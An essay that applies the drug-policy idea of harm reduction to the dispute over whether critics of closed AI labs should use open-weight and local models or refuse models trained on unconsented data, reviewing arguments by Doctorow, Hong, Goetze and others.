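# Open-Weight AI or a Boycott of Closed Labs: Harm Reduction as a Way of Deciding

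## Open weights, closed labs and the idea of harm reduction

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, whether or not its developer also publishes the training data and code. The companies behind the best-known AI systems, including OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, keep the parameters private, and customers send requests to the companies' computers. Some people who object to these companies think the better response is to use, build and release open-weight models, because this weakens the companies. Others answer that the developers of most open-weight models took the same writing, pictures and code without asking, so supporting those models rewards the taking. The case for open-weight models relies on harm reduction, an idea from drug policy that recommends the least damaging of the options people will realistically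 take.

### What a downloader can do with the weights

A language model turns text into numbers, combines them with billions of stored numbers called weights (or parameters), and calculates a probability for each token, a word or piece of a word, that might come next. Developers set the weights by training. A program predicts the next token in a passage, compares the prediction with the actual token, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After training on trillions of tokens, the developer has a file of weights, which it can keep private or publish.

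Anyone with the file and a big enough computer can run the model. They can also inspect it by recording the intermediate values that a question produces, which customers of an online service normally cannot do. And they can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on material they choose. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) gives the example of an engineer who trains a general model on Stephen Sondheim's lyrics so that it writes in Sondheim's style. OpenAI also lets customers fine-tune some models, but on its own servers and under its own rules about the material. Nobody supervises the fine-tuning of downloaded weights in this way, and according to the same paper, a determined person can remove a model's safeguards for less than 200 dollars.

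The file does not record how the model was made. Nobel and colleagues describe training as a form of compression that loses information, and compare the result to a cake whose ingredients nobody can confidently work out from a slice. A model can sometimes reproduce passages that recurred often in its training data, but the weights contain no index of works, and no block of numbers belongs to one novel or one photographer. Each work changed a great many weights slightly, and countless other works changed the same ones. So a user who learns that a developer trained on a certain book without permission cannot take the book out. Further training can make the model less likely to quote it. To be sure of removing its influence, someone would have to train the model again from the start without the book, which would take the original data, the code and a great deal of computing power.

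### Open-weight, fully open and closed

In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) distinguishes three kinds of model: those with public weights, those that also come with their training data and code, and those like Claude and GPT, which customers can use only through an online service. People often call both of the first two kinds "open source", which blurs the difference between them.

A closed lab is a company that offers its strongest models only through its own service and keeps their weights private. Anthropic is one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any publicly available closed model on 3 December 2026. A closed lab may still publish the weights of other models, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss in August 2025.

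The leading open-weight model on the same day was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337 to Fable 5.2's 368 on an index that combines many tests, a level that an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. Raschka adds that the closed labs may have reached it sooner with unreleased models, so the true gap could be wider. Using an open-weight model can also still mean paying its developer. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, offering the model immediately through its own apps and paid API and promising the weights by 4 November. By Lambert's summary, the licence on the preceding model, Kimi K3, requires firms that sell access to it to get a separate agreement once they pass a threshold of 20 million dollars.

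A fully open model comes with its training data and code as well as its weights. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released five such models at the end of November 2026. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, outsiders get the finished models, the training data and code, the evaluation results and 1,707 snapshots saved during training. The models are small, from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and they are base models, which continue a text and need further training before they make good assistants. They are not a replacement for Fable or Kimi. Larger fully open models exist, such as the Swiss model Apertus with 70 billion parameters, but there are few of them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the information about training data required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition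 of open source.

Published training data lets outsiders investigate where a model's abilities come from. In Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*, researchers traced a model's social reasoning back to its training texts and found that writing rich in dialogue and personal relationships had an outsized influence. Outsiders could not do this with Kimi or Claude. But a developer can publish a complete list of the works it used without having asked any author for consent.

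### Running a model locally

A local model is an open-weight model that runs on the user's own machine, with no payment or data going to its developer. Downloadable weights make this possible, but running the model can still be expensive. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between hosting a model on one's own hardware, renting a cloud computer to run it, and leaving the hosting entirely to another organisation. Somebody who rents a cloud computer to run Kimi sends no money or data to Moonshot AI, but they pay a cloud company, and the model is not local by this definition.

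TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active at any one time. All of them must be held in memory for the model to run at a reasonable speed. At one byte per parameter, that takes 2,800 gigabytes, or 35 of the 80-gigabyte processors that Solaiman and colleagues priced at roughly 25,000 dollars each. The processors alone would cost about 875,000 dollars, excluding servers and electricity. Compression can cut the figure, perhaps by half, but it would still be far beyond a household budget. The largest Olmicro model, at the same rate, needs under three gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. People who recommend local models to individuals usually mean small ones, so the choice is between a weaker model at home and a stronger one on somebody else's computers.

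### Where the training data come from

Developers gather most of their text with crawlers, programs that follow links from page to page and copy what they find. Many start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of the web, and add books, scientific papers, computer code, transcripts and sometimes licensed material. They filter out duplicates and junk and train on the rest. Training even the small Olmicro 2.7B took more than five trillion tokens, and at that scale developers rarely ask each author for permission. Many of those authors object that they published for readers, that they never agreed to supply a commercial product, and that the product may now compete with them. Developers reply that the pages were open to all and that a model learns general patterns from them. Some developers also used pirated copies of books, which is one reason the dispute has reached the courts.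 Here, "unconsented data" means material used without its makers' permission, whether or not the use was lawful.

Site owners can post a notice asking crawlers to stay away, and some developers honour such opt-outs. The Swiss AI Initiative, which builds Apertus, lists respect for opt-outs among the model's features. Honouring opt-outs is a weaker standard than asking permission first, because developers treat silence as agreement, and writers may be unable to post a notice on other people's sites where their work has been copied.

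### Harm reduction

Harm reduction took its present shape in the drug policy of the 1970s and 1980s. *A qualitative exploration of harm reduction in practice* traces it to the Netherlands, where the government had begun to recognise that strict enforcement of drug laws did social and political damage. *Harm reduction principles for healthcare settings* (Hawk, Coulter et al., 2017) connects its rise with hepatitis B and HIV, which both spread through shared needles. Needle exchanges swap used syringes for sterile ones, so that people who go on injecting are less likely to infect one another. Activists started the first American exchanges, and researchers then collected enough evidence to persuade state and local governments to pay for them on a large scale. *Harm reduction in the USA* judges the effect on HIV transmission remarkable. The programmes were still controversial, chiefly because,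 as *Harm reduction workforce, behavioral health, and service delivery in the USA* notes, opponents thought they condoned drug use.

Harm reduction is based on the expectation that the practice will continue. King (2020), in *Harm Reduction*, quotes a textbook that contrasts trying to get people to give up a risky habit with accepting that this is unrealistic and trying to make the habit less damaging. People can therefore get help without abstaining first. They can use a needle exchange without promising to quit, and *Harm reduction in hospitals* describes the starting point as "where a person is at" in their drug use. Quitting can remain a goal, though advocates disagree about how prominent it should be.

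Harm reduction also compares each option with what would otherwise happen, which philosophers and policy analysts call the baseline. A needle exchange looks bad compared with a city where nobody injects drugs, but good compared with one where people inject with dirty needles. The verdict in the AI dispute also depends largely on the baseline, and two correct comparisons can support opposite verdicts. When someone cancels a subscription to a closed service and runs a local model instead, the closed lab gets less money than before. Compared with using no generative AI at all, however, the switch adds a user to a model that its developer probably built on data used without consent.

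The rule is to choose the feasible option with the lowest expected harm, which is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. In an invented example, a town expects 50 new infections a year if it does nothing, 45 if it offers only a clinic for people ready to quit drugs, and 20 if it opens a needle exchange. If the town can afford only one programme and infections are the only harm considered, it would follow the rule by opening the exchange.

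Harm reduction sounds like consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong according to their outcomes alone, but the two can disagree because a consequentialist also counts benefits. Suppose one option does two units of harm and one of good, and another does five units of harm and twenty of good. Under the harm-reduction rule the first is better, while a consequentialist would choose the second. A rule that counts only harm also leans towards inaction, since a product nobody uses harms nobody. Drug workers avoid that conclusion because they assume that drug use will not stop.

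King doubts that harm reduction is consequentialist, although most of the writers quoted in the paper describe it that way. Defenders of supervised injection sites, where people inject drugs under medical care, count the overdose deaths that the sites prevent. They seldom count the effect on neighbouring property, or the business that dealers keep because their customers survive. Others have complained that the pleasures of drug use are left out too. King thinks the programmes rest on compassion for people who are badly off, and that the talk of net harm is a justification added afterwards. That historical claim is debatable, but it is hard to see how anyone could choose the least harmful option without first deciding which harms count, and whose.

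### Three kinds of agent

The feasible options depend on who is choosing. An individual user can pay for a closed service, use a free version of one, run a small local model, or go without AI. The user directly controls only their own money, data and habits.

An institution chooses on behalf of its staff, and sometimes of patients, pupils or customers, who may have no say. It can also afford its own servers or a model adapted to its work, which an individual cannot. The Swiss AI Initiative reports that the canton of Ticino uses a fine-tuned version of Apertus for in-house translation. Nobel and colleagues name Goldman Sachs, AT&T and DoorDash as users of Meta's open-weight Llama models for work such as customer service, document review and programming. Organisations of that size have more money at stake and greater duties to keep records confidential and answer for mistakes.

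A developer who releases a model's weights changes everyone else's options, and the release is very hard to reverse because copies stay in circulation after the original is gone. A company that runs its own service can watch for misuse and close accounts, but Solaiman and colleagues point out that models on private hardware are difficult or impossible to monitor. The expected harms and benefits of a release therefore include the results of what strangers do with the model. An argument that justifies running a downloaded model at home does not automatically justify publishing one.

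People who object to the closed labs have reached three different conclusions, which they argued over in public during 2026, with local models as one point of dispute. Supporters of open-weight models believe people should use, build and release them, because generative AI will continue anyway and these models leave closed labs with less money, data and control. Those who favour general refusal believe nobody should use a generative model built on unconsented data, including an open-weight one, because using it rewards taking data without consent. Advocates of a selective boycott believe customers should refuse a particular closed lab's products to change its conduct or weaken it, even if they keep using AI from other sources.

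## The case for supporting open-weight models

In *Six years of Pluralistic* (19 February 2026), the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow told his blog's readers that he had begun using a language model on his laptop to catch typos. Some objected, as he had expected. The longest replies came mostly from people who share his dislike of the AI companies, so the dispute was about what someone with that dislike should do.

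### Doctorow's argument

Doctorow copies each post, largely by hand, to a newsletter and several social networks. He reckons that a mistake takes ten times longer to fix at each stage it survives, and he cannot fix it at all once the post has gone out by email. So before publishing, he checks the text for typos with Ollama, which he calls "an open-source LLM" (large language model). It finds three or four each time, such as a repeated word or a correctly spelled but wrong word. About half the errors it reports are not errors, a rate he says is better than that of the grammar checker in Google Docs.

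Some readers, he guessed, would think that the way companies made these models taints any use of them. His answer comes down to five premises:

1. He checks his posts with a model that runs on his own laptop, and it is useful.
2. Almost all technology has tainted origins, so anyone who refused it on that ground would have to give up computers and the internet too.
3. Refusing a technology because its makers were bad people achieves nothing and costs the refuser something useful.
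4. Making free versions of a technology does take power from its makers.
5. Politics should not shrink to careful shopping.

He concludes that people who hate the AI companies should take over the technology instead of avoiding it, and that he does nothing wrong by running a model at home.

Doctorow's example for the fourth premise is Samba, free software that lets other computers share files with Windows machines. Its programmers worked out Microsoft's protocol themselves and gave the software away. Most open-weight models, however, were released by their own developers, as Google did with Gemma and Meta did with Llama, so outsiders did not have to seize the technology. Showing that such releases make the closed labs lose money or influence would require market evidence, which Doctorow does not give.

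The fourth premise is also about people who write and release software, while the first is about someone who downloads it. Doctorow could say that he helps the free version by using and recommending it, but his fifth premise makes that awkward, because choosing a local model over ChatGPT is also a consumer choice. If such choices are a poor substitute for politics, he has a reply to people who tell him to stop using a model, but no argument that anyone should use one.

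Doctorow also claims that scraping the web to build and analyse data sets is not unethical, since search engines do the same. But a harm-reduction argument has to start from a harm. If developers did authors no wrong, a local model is only a useful tool, not a lesser evil, as far as authors are concerned. So people who believe that developers wronged authors cannot use Doctorow's argument as it stands. They need one that admits the wrong and shows that local use reduces the harm.

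He came closer to that in July with *Discernment* (Doctorow, 2026), which leaves out the wicked inventors and answers complaints he had received from strangers. He tells those worried about the climate that running the model emits no more carbon than blurring a picture in an image editor. He answers privacy concerns with network logs in which the program sends and receives nothing. He also says the model won't make him a worse writer, because he asks it only to point out slips and has the experience to ignore bad suggestions.

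The first two replies are harm-reduction arguments, because they depend on a local model doing less damage than a hosted one. The energy reply is roughly right about the energy needed to run the model. A laptop that draws 60 watts for five minutes uses 5 watt-hours, as much as a 10-watt bulb uses in half an hour. But the reply leaves out the energy the developer used to train the model.

He has not changed his position on copying. He says a rule against copying published works to count their elements would also end search engines, the Internet Archive and the *Oxford English Dictionary*. He wants to stop AI companies from impoverishing creative workers, but he doubts that workers would gain if OpenAI paid a film studio for its catalogue.

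### What the critics object to

Hong Minhee, a free-software developer, also wants people to use and build open models, but thinks Doctorow misdescribed the opposition. In *Acting materialistically in an imperfect world*, Hong (2026) agrees on this point with the German critic tante, who had answered Doctorow two days after the February post. Doctorow had written as if people refused language models because they disliked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Hong lists their actual complaints as electricity and water use, data collected without consent, exploitative labelling work in poorer countries, and damage to shared resources such as open-source projects. These complaints concern what companies are doing now, and the second and third premises do not address them.

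Hong also grants tante's charge of a double standard. In the same post, Doctorow says he will not join the social network Bluesky because signing up would bind him permanently to terms he finds unacceptable. He has a partial defence, since Bluesky's terms would take away his own rights, while the model on his laptop takes nothing from him. But his critics are worried about the rights of authors whose work is in the training data, and it is hard to see why refusing on their behalf should count as fussy if refusing on his own behalf is principled.

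Doctorow calls this fussiness "purity culture", a phrase that usually refers to American evangelical campaigns for sexual abstinence. He means that some people care more about avoiding complicity than about results. That is a fair complaint against someone who would refuse a model even if refusing helped nobody, but not against someone who refuses because they expect their use to contribute to a continuing harm. That person may be wrong about the effect, but Doctorow would need evidence to show it. *Histomat of F/OSS* (Hong, 2026), an essay from the month before, raises a more practical worry about purity. If a project shuns contributors who use AI, someone has to decide whether debugging with ChatGPT counts, and Hong thinks such tests have split movements more often than they have helped them.

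*An Open Letter to Cory Doctorow*, which the Canadian blogger Brennan Brown published on 23 February 2026, repeats the point about present harms more angrily. The harms Brown lists include mental decline, psychosis, suicide and polluted water near data centres. Most of these come from heavy chatbot use or from the data centres themselves, and checking for typos with a model on a laptop adds little to either. Brown seems to partly accept this, writing that nobody will stop Doctorow from running a model offline. The letter also says that Brown would have respected a defence in which Doctorow admitted the harms were serious, weighed them against the use, and made a choice.

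That would have been a harm-reduction argument. *How to use a large language model ethically*, an undated guide on the personal website neonvagabond.xyz, makes one openly. Its first rule is to prefer local models, to avoid adding to the centralisation and surveillance of the economy or to the demand for new data centres. The guide accepts that data centres use no more water and energy in total than many other parts of a technological society, but objects that they concentrate the demand in places that cannot prepare for it. A local model also gives its owner some protection against a company quietly altering the answers.

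### Transistors and rockets

The second premise relies on analogies. Doctorow points out that every computer chip descends from the work of William Shockley, a racist who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor. The rockets that launch satellites descend from one that the Nazi engineer Wernher von Braun designed and slaves built in a death camp. The Nazis hurt themselves by rejecting Einstein's work as "Jewish science".

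Einstein's physics involved no wrongdoing, so that example shows only that people lose something by rejecting a true theory. Shockley's racism was a personal fault. He did not need it to make a transistor, and no victim's labour went into the device. The rocket is much closer to what critics say about training data, because the wrongdoing was part of making it.

But the camp closed in 1945, and using a satellite today doesn't encourage anyone to open another camp. AI developers, however, keep training new models and decide each time whose work to use. Many of the authors are alive and still publishing, so a developer could ask their permission or pay them. Brown makes the same distinction, arguing that the inventions of bigoted people from the past are not doing the damage now.

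A fairer analogy would include the continuing practice and the fact that a local user pays nothing. Suppose the rocket factory still used forced labour and gave its rockets away. People who took one would give the factory no money, and they would not free any prisoners by refusing. Most would still hesitate, and they would want to know whether demand for the free rockets helped the factory keep operating. Copying a novel is nothing like enslaving a person, so the comparison exaggerates the wrong. But unlike the satellite analogy, it raises the question of whether demand sustains the practice, which is the question that matters for a downloaded model.

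Doctorow could reply that the developer had finished training the model before he downloaded it to his laptop, and that running it again takes nothing more from anyone. For that one file, any wrong done in training is as much in the past as von Braun's. The reply is weaker if he replaces the file with each new release, or if download counts help developers justify the next round of training.

### Ollama and the unnamed model

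Ollama is a program that downloads and runs language models, much as a media player plays films. Doctorow described it as a language model itself, so it is unclear which model he has. MEDLab (2026), a laboratory at the University of Colorado, describes building a research assistant with two models, Google's gemma3:1b and Meta's llama3.2. Ollama runs the models, and another program, Open WebUI, provides the page that people see.

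Neither of Doctorow's posts names his model. His points about energy and privacy would hold for any small model that runs only on the laptop. His argument about freeing technology from its "monstrous forebears" is harder to judge, because the model could be OpenAI's own gpt-oss or a fully open model whose developer published the training data. Without the name, readers who care about consent cannot look up even the little that developers disclose about whose work they used.

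Brown also missed this gap and criticized Ollama. In the letter, Brown describes it as a venture-backed commercial product built on the unpaid work of people it doesn't properly credit. If so, Ollama is an embarrassing choice for Doctorow, who coined "enshittification" to describe how companies make their services worse as they extract more from their users.

Brown is right about the money. According to The Next Web's *Ollama raises $65M as its open-model runner hits nearly 9M developers*, the July 2026 investment brought Ollama's total funding to $88 million, so the company had already raised about $23 million when Brown wrote. Ollama also sells a cloud service for models too big for a laptop. Some users complained that the cloud service was drawing effort away from the free program, and the company replied that the free desktop app had not changed.

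The charge about credit is mostly right about the past. Ollama began as a convenient wrapper around llama.cpp, a free program that Georgi Gerganov started in March 2023. Llama.cpp made it practical to run Meta's Llama on ordinary laptops. Sleeping Robots' *Friends Don't Let Friends Use Ollama*, a hostile but detailed history from April 2026, agrees with Brown that for more than a year Ollama's front page on GitHub did not mention llama.cpp and its downloads lacked the copyright notice that the licence requires. A request to fix the notice went unanswered for over 400 days. A founder eventually added one line of credit at the bottom of the front page.

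It is less clear whether this broke the licence. When Jabrov posted the accusation on the programmers' forum Hacker News, in *Ollama violating llama.cpp license for over a year*, a commenter objected that Ollama's published source code did contain the notice. The licence requires the notice in "all copies or substantial portions of the Software". Programmers commonly include such notices with finished programs as well as source code, and this practice supports Brown's position.

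Brown also says Ollama was not actively giving improvements back. A file in Ollama's code repository (2026), dated three weeks before the letter, acknowledges that the program includes llama.cpp and says the team tries to contribute its changes. The file does not show how much they contributed.

Brown's technical complaints were right at the time. In mid-2025 Ollama had replaced llama.cpp with its own engine, built on a lower-level part of Gerganov's work. Brown says the new engine was 20 to 30 per cent slower. Sleeping Robots cites a larger gap from users' tests, 89 tokens a second against 161 for llama.cpp on the same hardware. But in May, PenguinPulse (2026), a Linux news site, reported that a test version of Ollama used llama.cpp directly again. The finished version followed in June, and Ollama thanked Gerganov and the llama.cpp maintainers by name in its announcement, *Improved performance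 and model support with GGUF* (2026).

None of this weakens the case for local models much. Someone who dislikes Ollama can run the same models with llama.cpp itself, though Sleeping Robots warns that the way Ollama stores its downloads makes them awkward to move. By contrast, a subscriber who leaves a closed lab loses access to its model.

### Who owns the models

Hong's own case begins with ownership. The January essay, *Histomat of F/OSS* (short for "historical materialism of free and open-source software"), answers a programmer who wanted others to block AI crawlers, leave the code-hosting site GitHub and shun people who use AI tools. Hong shares the anger at the companies but says, "I want my code to be used for LLM training." Hong objects when a company then turns the shared work of millions of programmers into a private product.

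In February Hong supported this with Marx's remark that workers needed time to distinguish machinery from its use by capital, and to attack that use instead of the machinery. On this view, the useful questions about a language model are who owns it, whose labour maintains it, who gets the surplus and whether any of that can change. Asking whether the model is pure is a waste of effort. Hong thinks tante and Doctorow, though on opposite sides, both make the mistake of passing a moral verdict on the technology itself.

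Hong first proposed a remedy based on copyleft software licences, which let anyone use and change a program on condition that they pass on the same freedom. The best known is the GPL. Its 1991 version stopped companies from distributing programs without the source code, a 2007 version dealt with devices that blocked modified software, and a sister licence covered programs that companies offer only over a network. Hong would add a licence for training. Developers could train on the code freely, but they would have to document their data and release the weights on the same terms, even if they offered the model only as an online service. Anyone who fine-tuned the model would have to do the same.

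A developer needs a licence only to do what the law would otherwise forbid, and Hong accepts that a competent lawyer could argue that training on a program does not create a derived work. If courts agree, developers can ignore the new conditions, and only social pressure would enforce the licence. By February Hong had partly accepted the charge of naivety and described licensing as one route among several, along with regulation that forces companies to release models and the slower work of building public ones.

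Hong argues against withdrawing code on the grounds that OpenAI and Anthropic already have copies, so programmers who hide their work now will mainly deprive open projects such as Llama and Mistral. This is true of old code, but the argument is weaker for new code, which programmers write all the time and closed labs also want. Llama is also an odd example of a vulnerable project, since its owner, Meta, is one of the richest companies in the world.

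Hong argues mainly for a positive good, models that belong to everyone, and would want them even if closed labs behaved well. The argument shares with harm reduction only the expectation that language models are here to stay. Most open-weight models fail Hong's standard because their developers disclose little about training data and because some licences, such as Kimi K3's, limit resale. Someone persuaded by Hong has a strong reason to support fully open models and a weaker one to support Kimi as a step towards them.

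The argument is hardest to extend beyond programmers when it comes to consent. People who publish free software have already chosen a licence that allows any use, but novelists and illustrators have not, and publishing a model's weights afterwards does not give developers their permission. Ben Werdmuller, who recommended the essay in a post under the same title, *Histomat of F/OSS*, adds a condition that Hong leaves out, that developers should not take material without its creators' knowledge or participation. Werdmuller gives Apertus as an example of a better model, though honouring opt-outs, as Apertus does, is still less than asking creators for permission.

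Hong replies in part that people also spend their lives absorbing others' work without permission and making something of their own from it. But in the same essay, Hong considers image generators a harder case, because a picture in a particular artist's style competes directly with that artist for work.

### Enclosure, privacy and repeatable experiments

In *keep your models close*, Buckenham compares closed language models to the enclosure of English common land, when landowners fenced off fields that villagers had farmed and grazed together. A language model condenses nearly everything people have put online, so a company that keeps one on its own servers charges the public for access to what the public made. Buckenham calls this "the enclosure of the mind". A model that people run on their own machines contains the same material, but they can alter it and use it as much as they like without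 paying a company for access.

The comparison with land is imperfect because villagers lost the fields, whereas books and websites are still available after a developer copies them. People can still complain that they have to pay for a product made partly from their own work. Releasing the weights resolves that complaint, at least for people with a machine that can run them, but it doesn't help authors who object to their work being used to train the model at all.

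Buckenham recognizes this and compares local models to the Pirate Bay, a site for sharing pirated films and music. Creators may reasonably resent subscription services for charging rent, and the site too, because "the gift was not theirs to give!" Still, the musicians Buckenham knows are much angrier with Spotify, which charges listeners every month and passes on little of the money. A few musicians' feelings are weak evidence, but the reasoning is a plain example of harm reduction because it ranks two bad arrangements without calling either of them good. Buckenham says that neither future is utopian.

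The privacy argument is more concrete. Buckenham transcribes recordings with MacWhisper, an app that runs a speech-recognition model on the user's own computer. Recordings can be sensitive, and with this app no cloud company receives them. A company also cannot withdraw the model or change its terms once it is on the disk. Local models make new software possible too. Buckenham would like to add a feature to their own app, Downpour, that automatically cuts people and objects out of photographs, but will not do so if every use costs money. These benefits do not depend on the misdeeds of closed labs, and the model inside MacWhisper in fact comes from one of those labs, OpenAI.

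According to Buckenham, the companies that release weights are mostly large firms that have fallen behind and fear paying rent to the leaders. Users therefore depend on a strategy that could change. Buckenham also admits that people can fine-tune a downloaded image model to make child abuse images, or get bomb-making instructions from a language model. Running MacWhisper at home contributes nothing to these misuses, but a developer deciding whether to publish weights has to take them into account.

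In *Open ‘AI’ models are the future*, Styler, a linguist at the University of California, San Diego, is less troubled by misuse. Styler dismisses Anthropic's warnings about open models as an attempt to protect its income, and compares them to scribes' claims that literacy was too dangerous for the masses. Anthropic does have that motive, but its warnings could still be true.

Styler also calls it "quite morally interesting" for companies to treat everyone else's work as open and the resulting model as their property. That is a good point about consistency, but a company could become consistent either by releasing the model or by no longer using other people's work without asking. Authors who never gave permission would presumably prefer the second option.

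Styler's main argument is about science. A researcher who sends questions to a closed service cannot confirm that today's model is the one that answered yesterday, and does not know what the company does to a question before the model receives it. If the results change, the cause might be the experiment or an unannounced update. A downloaded model stays the same until its owner changes it, so the researcher can change one thing at a time, compare it with another model, and give other laboratories the exact version to test. Open weights would provide this benefit even if every closed lab were honest and generous. They are enough for repeating an experiment, but researchers also need the training data to find out where a model's behaviour came from, as the Georgia Tech team did with Olmo.

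## The case for refusing all models built on unconsented data

Doctorow, Hong and Styler mostly discuss what people can do with a model once it exists. People who favour general refusal object to how developers made it, and a lower price or a downloadable file doesn't change that. Their objection therefore applies to OpenAI's gpt-oss on a laptop as much as to ChatGPT. It would not apply to a model trained only on public-domain work or work used with its makers' consent.

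### Theft of labour

The philosopher Trystan Goetze gives the fullest defence of this view in *AI Art is Theft* (2024). Goetze starts from artists' complaint that image generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion steal from them, and asks what kind of theft this could be.

Plagiarism, which means taking credit for someone else's work, is a slightly better comparison for AI image generation than stealing a painting, because no painter has lost a painting. Generators occasionally reproduce a training picture almost exactly, and users can ask for pictures in the manner of a named artist, as many did with the Polish fantasy painter Greg Rutkowski. But near-copies are uncommon, and users can make pictures without imitating anyone in particular, so the comparison with plagiarism would not make every use of a generator theft.

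Goetze settles on the theft of labour, drawing on the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke. Locke argued that people own themselves and therefore their labour, so they come to own what they make by mixing that labour with materials anyone may use. Just as a farmer can come to own unclaimed land by working it, an artist who makes a new picture from language, stories, techniques and old pictures in the public domain owns the new picture. Someone who takes that picture to build a product is like a baker who makes a cake from stolen grain. The baker has worked too, but has no right to the cake because he had no right to the grain.

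Giving away a model trained on stolen work does not undo the theft. Stable Diffusion, one of the programs Goetze says were built on stolen work, has had downloadable weights since 2022. Goetze extends the charge to text, sound and code, and so to ChatGPT and any other system built on work that developers took without permission.

### How artists borrow from each other

Artists also learn from one another's pictures without asking. Calling any use of a work without permission theft would make most art theft. If artists' borrowing is harmless because nobody loses anything, training looks harmless too. Inference Magazine's *bohemians at the gate* gives the example of Kawano, who made a picture modelled on Mondrian's, and calls it "a little silly to mandate consent for making art". Giving Mondrian too broad a right over his work would have closed off ideas that later artists needed.

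Goetze answers that artists who post their work expect other artists to learn from it, and usually welcome this. Most did not know that companies were collecting billions of pictures to train software. Goetze compares them to Facebook users who share news with their friends and then discover that advertisers are using it. Where no custom permits a use, anyone who wants to use the work that way has to ask, and a developer who doesn't ask treats the artist merely as a means.

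Goetze's other answer is that generators differ from human artists in speed and scale. A painter studies a limited number of works and paints slowly, while a generator draws on its whole training set and produces pictures fast enough to displace the artists whose work it was trained on. Those artists lose income and opportunities, while companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI gain. Goetze thinks royalties would not fix this, because the artists would still lose work.

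This second answer partly depends on who gains. If a developer gives the weights away, large companies no longer keep all the benefits, and an illustrator can use the model too. But a free generator is also a cheaper rival to that illustrator. So releasing the weights may make the distribution of benefits fairer in one way and less fair in another, and the data would still have been used without consent.

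The answer about custom also has a weakness, because no custom exists for a new technology until people have lived with it for a while. Doctorow points out that nobody had agreed to search engines when they began copying the web. *Why I Don't Use AI*, published by the programmers' association ACCU, replies by describing the older arrangement as a bargain in which a service uses a site's material and sends it visitors in exchange. A model that answers the question itself sends the site no visitors, whether the model is local or hosted.

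ACCU also points out that free and open-source work comes with licence terms, which complicates Hong's case. Programmers who publish free software usually allow any use, but many licences require credit, the condition that Ollama failed to meet for more than a year. A model trained on thousands of programs normally provides no credit for any of them.

### Which right does training infringe?

Calling training theft implies that creators have a property right against it. Copyright restricts copying, and a finished model mostly holds statistical patterns rather than copies. In *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, a commentary in *Philosophy & Technology*, Bozenhard (2026) argues that anyone who alleges theft therefore has to describe a right that would let creators stop AI training without also letting them stop other people from learning.

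Bozenhard examines two arguments by the philosopher James McIntyre. In the first, McIntyre supposes that creators have a right as strong as a patent, which restricts more than copying. People could still learn from a protected work because their freedom of thought usually outweighs the creator's right, but a model has no moral status and so no such freedom. But McIntyre doubts that creators have a right that strong.

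In a second attempt, McIntyre compares websites to art galleries. A gallery can let visitors look at the pictures but forbid photographs, and a site owner can likewise admit readers but forbid crawlers. Bozenhard objects that this protects whoever owns the site. Illustrators who rely on Instagram to find customers have to accept the terms of its owner, Meta, which trains its models on public posts dating back to 2007. Few can bargain with a company of that size or afford to leave.

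Bozenhard proposes instead that creators have "inspirational responsibility", meaning they are accountable for how they use other people's work. Readers can praise James Joyce for how he used the *Odyssey* in *Ulysses*, or blame a plagiarist, but nobody can sensibly praise or blame a model, or ask it for its reasons. Bozenhard thinks this difference could justify restricting AI training but not human learning.

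But nobody can blame a camera either, and photographers are still responsible for how they use one. Developers could likewise be responsible for what they train on. Bozenhard considers a similar reply and says only that responsibility might then be spread across too many people. The commentary also leaves open what property right would follow from the idea.

*Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* proposes giving copyright holders a new right over AI training. *why training ai cant be ip theft* (2025), an opposing blog post, criticizes rights-holders for already talking as if such a right existed. If the right has to be created, "theft" is a doubtful word for what developers did before it existed.

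The case for refusal can hold even if using data without consent is not called theft. Goetze mentions someone who secretly copies another person's notes, which is wrong whether or not the notes are legally property. People can have a duty to ask each other's permission even when no property right is involved. The case for general refusal is therefore stronger as a complaint about consent than about stolen goods.

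### Consent to training and consent to outputs

Even permission might not be enough. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, write from Hugging Face, a company that hosts many of the open-weight models people download. They start from medical ethics, where rules on informed consent developed after the Second World War in response to wartime experiments. A patient has to understand the proposal, agree freely and be capable of deciding. Pistilli and Trevelin think AI training undermines consent in three ways:

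- **Scope.** A voice actor who records for audiobooks cannot foresee everything the model might later say in that voice, which could include hate speech or financial advice.
- **Time.** A person can leave a medical study, but cannot take their data back out of a trained model unless the developer trains it again.
- **Autonomy.** Someone who agrees today may help to build a system that restricts them later, as when a lender uses financial histories to decide who gets credit.

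Publishing a model's weights makes it harder to honor consent that is later withdrawn. A closed lab could in principle retrain its model without the withdrawn data and replace the old one on its servers, but a developer who has released the weights cannot recall the copies. People who want consent to be revocable therefore have a reason to prefer closed models, which complicates the argument that open weights are the less harmful choice.

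The argument about scope is most convincing for voices and faces, because a fake recording can make a real person appear to say something they never said. It is weaker for a novel that slightly influenced billions of weights. People also knowingly give open-ended permission, as programmers do with free software licences. If consent required them to foresee every output, nobody could validly license anything to a model developer, even if asked.

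Artists interviewed for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists, took a more moderate view. One compared a consented data set to a "base", a drawing that its maker publishes for others to build on, and scraping to tracing somebody's picture. Another said that consent would make generative AI feel "a lot more ethical", but still worried that her art might help someone make images that demean other people.

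### Benefiting from someone else's wrong

A person who downloads a model did not collect the training data, but is still connected to the wrong if downloads encourage developers to take more. The political philosopher Daniel Butt offers a connection that would hold even if downloads had no such effect. In *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007), Butt argues that people who condemn an act as unjust should also want its effects undone, and that they cannot sincerely condemn it while keeping what they gained from it at the victims' expense. Innocent beneficiaries can therefore owe the victims something.

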